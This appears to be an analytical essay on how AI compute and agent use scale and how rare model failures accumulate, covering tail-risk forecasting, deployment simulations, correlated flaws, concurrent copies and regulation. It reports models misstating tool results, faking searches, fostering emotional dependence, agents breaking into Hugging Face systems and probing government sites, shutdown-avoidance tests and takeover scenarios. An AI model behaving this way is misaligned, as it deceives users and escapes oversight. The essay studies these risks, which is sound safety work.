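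Total compute can fall even while token use is rising. In Matsuoka's downside case, compute per token falls by 35% a year, so token use has to grow at least 1.54-fold a year to keep total compute from falling. He assumes that token growth slows from threefold in 2026 to 1.1-fold in 2030, so demand for compute peaks around 2028. In his own judgement, there is a 25% chance of a crash, with token growth below 1.7-fold a year, and a 20% chance that token growth stays above 2.5-fold.

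### Which factor matters most?

The earlier decomposition used an invented example with 750 million chat users, each using 6,000 tokens a day, and 20 million agent users, each using 4 million. If those are the figures for 2026, and by 2030 chat users double, agent users grow fivefold, and tokens per user triple in both groups, token use grows 14.5-fold. If compute per token also falls by 30% a year, total compute grows 3.5-fold.

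The table changes one factor at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are judgements. The high figure for chat users is 3.75 billion, well below the 6.3 billion people online, and the high figure for agent users is 400 million, a third of ChatGPT's weekly users today.

| Factor changed | Low case | High case | Growth in total compute, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chat users | 1.1-fold | 5-fold | 3.5- to 3.6-fold |
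| Tokens per chat user | no growth | 10-fold | 3.4- to 3.7-fold |
| Number of agent users | 2-fold | 20-fold | 1.4- to 13.7-fold |
| Tokens per agent user | no growth | 10-fold | 1.2- to 11.4-fold |
| Compute per token | falls 45% a year | falls 15% a year | 1.3- to 7.6-fold |

The number of agent users affects total compute most, closely followed by how much each of them uses. The number of chat users gets the most publicity but has almost no effect. Even five times as many would raise the total by only a few per cent, since agents already use 95% of the tokens in this invented world. Real services probably have a larger share of chat, but chat would have to be a much larger part of total compute to change this ranking.

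The row for compute per token assumes that cheaper tokens don't affect use. With ε = 0.7, slower efficiency gains would reduce use a little, and the range would narrow to between 2.6- and 4.4-fold. With ε = 1.3, the range would be 2.8- to 4.7-fold, but faster efficiency gains rather than slower ones would produce the larger figure. At ε = 1, total compute would grow 3.5-fold however fast efficiency improved. Better measurements of elasticity would therefore improve long-range forecasts more than better measurements of efficiency alone.

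If every factor in the table took its high value, total compute would grow about 100-fold in four years, less than the 134-fold growth in capacity implied by Epoch AI's 3.4-fold annual trend. In the middle case, compute grows about 1.4-fold a year, which almost exactly matches Matsuoka's estimate for the capacity already announced.

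## How do rare failures add up as use grows?

Every extra message or agent task is another occasion on which an AI system can fail. The exposure to a given failure is the number of occasions on which it could happen, and the failure rate is the share of those occasions on which it does. Multiplying them gives the average number to expect:

expected failures = exposure × failure rate

The number of chances for a rare failure grows with the first two factors of compute demand, the number of users and tasks per user. If users double and each sends 1.5 times as many messages, the failure rate has to fall by two thirds to keep the number of failures constant.

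For the worst failures, the chance of even one matters more than the average. If pᵢ is the probability of failure on occasion i, then 1 − pᵢ is the probability that the occasion goes well. Multiplying these over all occasions (written Π) gives the probability that nothing goes wrong, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

When every pᵢ is small, the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures.

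| Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

The two columns, the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one, are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It correctly gives an average of one harmful output a day, but its formula also puts the chance of at least one at 100%, when it is 63%. The two quantities are nearly equal only when the expected number is far below one.

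### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose a developer tests a model on m questions and it fails none of them. Three steps give the highest failure rate consistent with this result.

1. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of m clean tests is (1 − p)ᵐ, or about e^(−pm).
2. This chance falls to 5% when pm is about 3.
3. A rate above 3/m would therefore have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs, so 3/m is a 95% upper bound.

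If a model passes n tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 2.5 million failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 7.5 billion clean tests, equal to three days of ChatGPT messages.

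The rule also assumes that the test questions are independent and resemble real use. If a developer writes 30 versions of each of 100 questions, the 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, which would raise the bound to about 3%.

The failure rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models waste compute by writing extremely long answers. To avoid needing huge samples, they estimated the rate in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, the extreme rate is one in 1,000. Each stage needs only enough samples to measure a one-in-ten event, and they used as few as 200 queries. The estimates varied substantially with how the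 prompts were randomly generated, so they use them to compare models, not to estimate how often the failure happens to real users.

### Counting near misses

A model may refuse a dangerous request and comply when somebody asks again, so a test that records only whether a reply was harmful doesn't show how likely a harmful reply was. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the behaviour in question. If a model answers the same question 1,000 times and gives dangerous instructions in three of them, the elicitation probability is about 0.3%.

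A model that refuses a harmful request often still has some chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five openly published models. They first took each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers to every request and used an automated judge to identify the harmful ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
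|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes also add up over 10,000 tries. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. If the judge is equally reliable on all five models, Olmo's result of 17.9% means that the judge wrongly flags at most about one answer in 50,000. Mistakes at that rate could explain all of Olmo's result but not the figures of 64% and above.

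Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. For example, an answer that the altered model was 1,000 times as likely to give as the original counted as a thousandth of an answer. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but only for models whose weights they had.

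Ordinary rewording greatly changed the chance of a harmful reply. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one-in-8-million chance of replying harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance with the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, none of them designed as an attack. Most rewordings had a smaller effect, but a provider that handles billions of messages will receive many wordings of the same request.

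### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues use the near misses in a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more queries. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. It is −2.44 for one in 100,000, −1.93 for one in 1,000 and 0.37 for one in two. The forecast then takes four steps.

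1. Rank the scores of the m test queries. About i/(m + 1) of all queries should score above the i-th highest, so the top score in 1,000 tests marks roughly the top thousandth.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
3. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.
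4. Convert the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

Jones and colleagues print the third formula with log n − b, but the sign should be plus. Their preceding line leads to log n + b, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives that version.

In an invented example, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001% and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. The line through these two points has a = −4.51 and b = −15.62.

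| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |

The model looks safe in the test, but the forecast for a million queries includes one that triggers a failure more than a fifth of the time. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give 99.3% for 1,000 queries, while the test found 0.1%.

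The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls in a nearly straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues give some reasons to expect their score to behave this way, but they rely mainly on finding that it works.

They forecast three measures of risk.

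- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once, which is the formula 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) again.

The measures can differ widely. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

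To test the method, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results over 10,000 to 500,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

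| Measure | Tail fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is about 50-fold, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or about 3,000-fold. The tail fit underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. That difference may matter more for safety decisions than the average error, since an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

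The method also worked on misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does when it can act.

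All the models date from 2024. The forecasts cover at most three orders of magnitude, but a day of ChatGPT messages is almost six orders of magnitude more than 3,000 tests. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method can badly underestimate risk when the small test misses a rare kind of query. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models they tried. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of nearly 100. Random noise, by contrast, tends to make the forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the tail of their scores is easier to extrapolate. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game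 where the model guards a password, but nobody has tried it on a large commercial system.

### Forecasts against real traffic

The best check on such forecasts so far comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used an automated grader to check these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations after its release.

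The table compares forecast and measured rates for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The last column applies the measured rate to 2.5 billion replies a day. These figures only indicate scale, because GPT-5.4's Thinking version produces only some of ChatGPT's replies.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Measured per 100,000 replies | Failures per day at 2.5 billion replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 93,000 |
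| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 130,000 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 | 800,000 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 880,000 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 5.2 million |

Most forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for the calculator failure, was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between their simulation and the live product, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have kept every error below a factor of about 2.5.

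Overall, though, the simulation did no better than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one. It did do better where rates changed by at least half, and it predicted the direction of those changes correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI staff wrote the study and chose the categories. They finalized the forecasts before looking at the real results, but they had already improved the method after GPT-5.4's release.

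Even this study was too small to rule out rare failures. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. Assuming their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, they could rule out rates above about 0.003%. At 2.5 billion replies a day, a new failure just below that rate would still happen about 70,000 times a day. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

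The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate falls. Unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 3.7 with GPT-5.4, a drop of a third in about seven months. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about 1.3-fold over roughly the same period. If messages per user kept growing 1.6-fold a year, and if these failure rates held for all of ChatGPT, the number of these unsafe replies rose by about a tenth.

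### A crisis, a bad reply and a harm

Prevalence figures often describe a chatbot's users rather than its behavior. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users show signs of distress. The third column multiplies its estimates by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* does the same calculation for the first two rows.

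| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per day, at 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 1.25 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 750,000 |

If the shares stayed the same, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in late 2026 would include 840,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning. Adding up weekly figures over a year would count the same people many times.

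OpenAI warns that the estimates are uncertain because signs of crisis are so rare. If 700 in every million users are in crisis, a detector that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users would flag 630 people in crisis and about 1,000 who are not, so most of its flags would be false alarms. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as a bad reply is uncertain too.

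People have mental health crises without ChatGPT, so these figures don't show that it caused anyone's distress. Estimating harm requires three quantities: how many users are in a crisis, how often the model replies badly to them, and how often a bad reply makes the crisis worse.

OpenAI reported signs of suicidal thinking in about 50 of every 100,000 messages, and unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a rough estimate that about 7% of messages with signs of suicidal thinking got an unsafe reply. The measurements cover different dates, models and definitions, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

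Nobody has good data on how often a bad reply does harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete counts of conversations in which chatbots encourage self-harm among US users. Exposure is clearly large, because a survey it cites found that 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week.

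*Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates how often conversations with Anthropic's Claude could distort a person's view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. Severe potential for each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At the study's rate for distorted views of reality, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for that harm. This figure counts conversations where distortion could happen, not people harmed, though the study also found some cases where it had happened.

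The rate also depends heavily on the subject. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at about 8%, while software development made up about 40% of use and carried very little risk. The mix effect therefore applies to failures as well as compute. If personal problems make up a larger share of conversations, failures can rise faster than the number of conversations, even if the model doesn't change.

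User complaints are a poor measure of how often AI fails. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examined a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures. Another 9% were mixed, so a provider that relied on users to object would clearly see only about one failure in eight. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and people may react differently to newer models.

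### Choosing what to count

A billion users can be the right exposure for one risk and almost irrelevant to another.

| Risk | Unit of exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user in crisis, or dependent on a chatbot | People who use it in a given period | The condition belongs to a person, however many messages that person sends |
| A false or unsafe reply | Replies, separated by subject | Each reply can fail, and rates differ widely between subjects |
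| Gradual distortion of someone's beliefs | Conversations, especially long ones | The harm can build up over many messages |
| An agent deletes data or breaks into a system | Agent actions, such as running a command | One task can involve hundreds of actions |
| A criminal obtains dangerous instructions | Attackers' attempts | Ordinary users rarely ask |
| A flaw built into a model | Model releases | Every copy of a release has the same flaw |

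With agents, the number of chances for a failure can grow quickly without any new users. If a million people each give agents five tasks a day, and each task takes 40 actions, the agents take 200 million actions a day. If one action in 10 million fails, that makes 20 failures a day. If each person gives agents 50 tasks a day instead, there are 200 failures a day.

Some of these failures are serious enough that one is too many, so the chance of at least one is more informative than the average number. *PosteriorBench* (2026) cites a case in which OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another in which agents working on ordinary data retrieval tasks tried to hack government websites.

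For misuse, the number of attackers and their persistence matter much more than the size of the user base. Suppose 1,000 attackers each try 10,000 times, and each attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of success. About 100 attempts succeed, and another billion ordinary users would barely change that. If the provider blocks accounts after 100 failed attempts and attackers can't easily open new ones, about one attempt succeeds in total. Real attackers would probably succeed more often than this, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it.

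### When all copies share a flaw

The formula 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) assumes that failures on different occasions are independent, like separate rolls of dice. Failures across copies of a model are not independent, because the copies run the same weights and often receive the same standing instructions from the provider.

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of having a flaw that makes it fail on one reply in 1,000, and without the flaw it never fails this way. At 2.5 billion replies a day, the provider has a 99% chance of seeing no such failures and a 1% chance of seeing about 2.5 million a day. The expected number is 25,000 a day, but the provider would see close to that number every day only if each reply failed independently at the average rate of one in 100,000.

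Treating the failures as independent therefore overstates the chance of at least one, giving nearly 100% here instead of 1%. It also badly understates the chance of a very large number. This matters most where harm grows faster than the number of failures. If an attack on a power grid needed 100 agents to misbehave at once, and each did so independently 1% of the time, the chance would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. If one trigger set off all of them, the chance could be as high as 1%. Correlated failures also weaken safeguards that use one copy of a model to check another, because both may overlook the same mistake.

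In Williams and colleagues' data, failure rates changed at the same time when a provider changed its model. Replies that encouraged emotional dependence rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4, while unsafe replies about self-harm fell. The calculator failure appeared with GPT-5.1 and was three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. Rates also varied a lot while a model was in service, and Williams and colleagues think updates to the standing instructions may be part of the reason.

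Billions of safe messages are much less reassuring than they seem about a flaw that affects a whole release. They are good evidence about the current model in ordinary use, but they count as only one trial of whether the developer's training produces flawed models. Williams and colleagues studied four releases. If none of the four had a particular catastrophic flaw, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one has it would be 53%. (The exact formula for m releases is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), since the rule of three is too rough for so few trials.) This bound also assumes that releases are independent, although developers build each model with much of the same data and methods as the last.

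Flaws shared by every copy of a model are easier to find and repair if they show up often. A flaw that spoils one reply in 1,000 produces millions of examples a day, and correcting the model fixes every copy. A provider is much less likely to notice a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, such as a particular kind of emergency, and every copy that meets those circumstances can fail at once.

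## What does total compute show about risk that user numbers miss?

A flaw that every copy of a model shares can do more damage when more copies run at once. User numbers are a poor guide to how many copies are running, because one person can start dozens of agents and an AI company can run thousands without any customers. Chips are a better guide because every copy needs them, whoever starts it.

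### How many copies can run at once?

Concurrent copies are the instances of a model that a given stock of chips can run at the same time. Their number is the chips' total output divided by the speed of one copy:

concurrent copies = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second for each copy

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could together produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025, assuming that each user would want at least 35 tokens a second.

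| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

A rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second could run about 11,400 copies at 35 tokens a second each. The rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory is enough for this many copies, which would need 3.2 terabytes at about 280 megabytes of stored results per copy.

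The 35 tokens a second is a rough estimate of the slowest speed people find acceptable. In Epoch AI's spot checks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 generated 30 to 35 tokens a second and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 50 to 60. At 60 tokens a second, the top row of the table would fall to about 330 million copies, although the chips would produce the same amount of text.

The table also assumes that every chip runs Kimi K2.6, which is about as capable as OpenAI's best model of August 2025. GPT-5.5 is more capable and costs 7.5 times as much per output token. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross profit and that Kimi's price is close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token takes very roughly 3.75 times as much chip time, and the same chips could run only 4 to 150 million copies of GPT-5.5.

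A single company can run far fewer copies. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about the computing power of 9,700 racks of GB200 chips. If these chips did nothing else, they could run about 3 million to 110 million copies of Kimi K2.6, or 700,000 to 30 million copies of a model like GPT-5.5. Dario Amodei's figure of "millions" of copies of a frontier model falls within both ranges, though he was counting only the chips that trained it.

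Actual use is much lower than capacity. If models process 8 to 25 input tokens for each output token, Exponential View's world total of 5 billion tokens a second includes 190 to 560 million output tokens. That is the output of 5 to 16 million model copies, each producing 35 tokens a second.

### Are copies workers?

The figure of 570 million copies doesn't show how many people's work they could do. At 35 tokens a second, each copy writes nearly 1,600 words a minute, faster than any person, and can run around the clock. But much of that text is reasoning or failed attempts, and a copy that can't do a job at all contributes nothing to it, however fast it writes.

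Even useful output is a poor measure of labour. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, points out that this does not mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. He tried several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total effective output. The result assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling assumptions, and he says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

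The parts of a job that agents can't do limit how much output extra copies can add. Suppose people spend a fifth of their time reviewing code and agents do everything else instantly. Output can then rise at most fivefold, even with a million agents. This is Amdahl's law, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The number of copies is therefore better treated as an upper limit on AI labour than as an estimate.

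### More compute per task, fewer copies

Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more compute or by letting it use more compute on each task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that the second route greatly reduces how many copies can run on the day a model is released. The example below illustrates the argument with an invented starting number.

1. The chips that trained a model can afterwards run 2 million copies of it.
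2. The developer gets its next gain in ability by using 100 times as much compute per task, instead of by training a bigger model.
3. Each copy now occupies 100 times as many chips, so the same chips run 20,000 copies, or 1% as many.

A new model would therefore change the world more slowly at first. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord adds that the developer could keep all 2 million copies and run each 100 times slower. The same amount of work would get done each day either way. He cites Amodei's estimate that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so a hundredfold slowdown would leave them working at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

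The essay's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in compute per task improves a model about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute, so matching a tenfold increase in training takes about 27 times as much compute per task. But a model trained with ten times the compute usually has about three times as many weights and takes about three times as much compute to run. The smaller model therefore needs about nine times as much compute per task as the larger one to match it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Ord puts this figure at about ten.

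Ord says each new GPT generation used something like 100 times as much compute as the last. If transformative AI needs two more such steps and developers achieve both by increasing inference compute, he argues, every use will cost 10,000 times as much. A system on track to do human-level work for a dollar an hour would cost $10,000 an hour, and few firms would use it. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model came close to this extreme. According to Ord, it wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

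Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, found this reassuring for anyone worried about AI systems that escape human control. Even if the first superhuman system tried to take over, the world wouldn't have enough chips to run the copies it needed. Researchers could also study such a system for years before it became cheap. Ord agreed, but he expects costs to keep falling, so this protection would be temporary.

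The delay might be short. If the world's capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, it will grow 100-fold in a little under four years, which would restore the number of copies. If compute per token also falls by 30% a year, this would take about three years. Ord notes that leading companies may already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres that served GPT-4. If so, after a hundredfold increase in compute per task, they could still run about as many copies as in 2023.

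A more fundamental objection is that developers can use the extra compute during training. They let a model work on problems for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In each round, copies of the program played 25,000 games, searching thousands of positions per move, and DeepMind trained the next version on the results. It repeated this roughly 1,160 times. With search, the final program had a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. Without search, it rated 3,055, the level of a professional. If the same method worked for language models, the finished model would be capable and need little compute to run, so the developer could run a very large number of copies on the first day. Ord thinks it could work but doesn't know whether it will,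 and in October 2025 he saw no sign that any company had managed it with a language model.

Running fewer copies also doesn't protect against every kind of misuse. Someone who steals a model still has to pay for the compute to run it, which makes theft less attractive to anyone who wants to serve millions of customers. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few excellent answers, and longer inference lets more models give them. The technical report makes this point, though the earlier essay doesn't, and the report claims only that inference "somewhat" reduces the value of protecting a model's weights.

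### Use without users

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own models. The 30,000 or so agents inside Anthropic made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. That is about one decision per agent every 80 seconds, around the clock. All of this work could continue even if Anthropic stopped selling Claude.

OpenAI gives no comparable number, but it says that its researchers run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use is growing faster than other teams' use.

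Internal use matters for safety because a company may run its newest models on its own systems before outsiders can test them. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Total compute includes this activity but doesn't show its share. Outsiders can estimate that share only when a company publishes its accounts or chooses to disclose it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that evidence on how far AI has automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. Anthropic's figures are more detailed than most, but they cover one platform and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

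### What the law counts

Lawmakers use several of the measures discussed so far to decide which models and companies need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act puts additional duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which quotes the text in force since July 2026, gives two ways for a model to qualify. It can have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or the European Commission can designate it based on criteria in Annex XIII.

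Two of those criteria concern reach. The Commission must consider whether a model has a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified parts of the Act in July, left both criteria unchanged, and both appear in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

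The threshold of 10,000 business users is low for a leading model. OpenAI alone had 9 million paying business users worldwide in February 2026, though the Act may count them differently. The test also counts users with access regardless of how much they use the model. Another criterion covers a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the European Commission says in its guidance on agents that these can be decisive for designation. This criterion comes closest to covering what an agent could do in the world, but it has no numerical threshold.

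California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, instead covers publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users.

| Legal test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
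| Training compute (EU, California) | How much it took to build the model, as a stand-in for ability | All later use, and ability gained from more compute per task |
| 10,000 business users (EU) | Firms with access | Use per firm, agents, the provider's own use |
| Registered end-users (EU) | People with accounts | Search summaries and other use without an account |
| Autonomy and tools (EU) | What one copy could do | How many copies run |
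| A million monthly visitors or users (California) | People reached | Use per person, the provider's own use |
| Revenue (California) | Roughly, paid use multiplied by price | Free use, the provider's own use |

None of these tests measures tasks per user or tokens per task, which account for most of the recent growth in agent use. Revenue comes closest, because customers who use more usually pay more, but it excludes a company's own use of its models.

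Training-compute thresholds also miss what a model gains from using more compute per task. On Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, would perform like one at the threshold if it used 27 times as much compute per task. In a more extreme example, he has the same model match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by using 10,000 times the compute per task. Many techniques stop improving results long before that point, so this example shows a possible outcome, not the usual one. Adding compute per task to the threshold would not easily solve the problem, because the same model would then be above or below the line depending on who was using it and how. The essay describes this as the difference between regulating dangerous objects and regulating dangerous uses of them.

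Researchers were already arguing about these thresholds before reasoning models became common, and Ord cites papers on both sides. He would keep the thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute, but would add tests of what models can do when given a lot of inference compute. He thinks the EU Act would allow this and California's law wouldn't. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the reasoning behind the EU rules, also treats training compute as only one of several relevant measures that approximate a model's abilities, and says the threshold should change as technology does. The threshold had not changed by April 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months and found no commitment from the Commission to update it. However, LexisNexis'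 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

The EU rules mostly don't cover internal use. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that models used only for research and development before they go on the market are exempt. Ord worries that companies could make their best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. California's SB 53 goes a little further than the EU rules by requiring the largest developers to summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

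### Who checks the output?

Somebody has to review the conversations that a provider's safety systems flag, and this work grows with use. If a service has a billion conversations a day and its automatic detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, reviewers have a million false alarms to check each day.

reviewers needed = conversations per day × false alarm rate ÷ flags one reviewer can check per day

The detector raises a million false alarms a day. A reviewer who checks 200 a day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and the provider needs 5,000 reviewers every day, including weekends. If the number of conversations doubles, the provider needs 10,000 reviewers or a detector with half the false alarm rate. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to flag only the clearest cases, but then the detector misses more real problems.

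Agent tasks give reviewers much more to read. The 40-step task in the earlier example contains 88,000 tokens, counting each only once, or about 66,000 words. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute takes 4.4 hours, so a reviewer could finish fewer than two such tasks a day. If the million flagged conversations were all agent tasks of this length, reading them in full would take about 550,000 reviewers, even though the number of users and conversations would be the same. The amount of checking depends on the amount of new text, so uncached tokens predict it much better than the number of users does.

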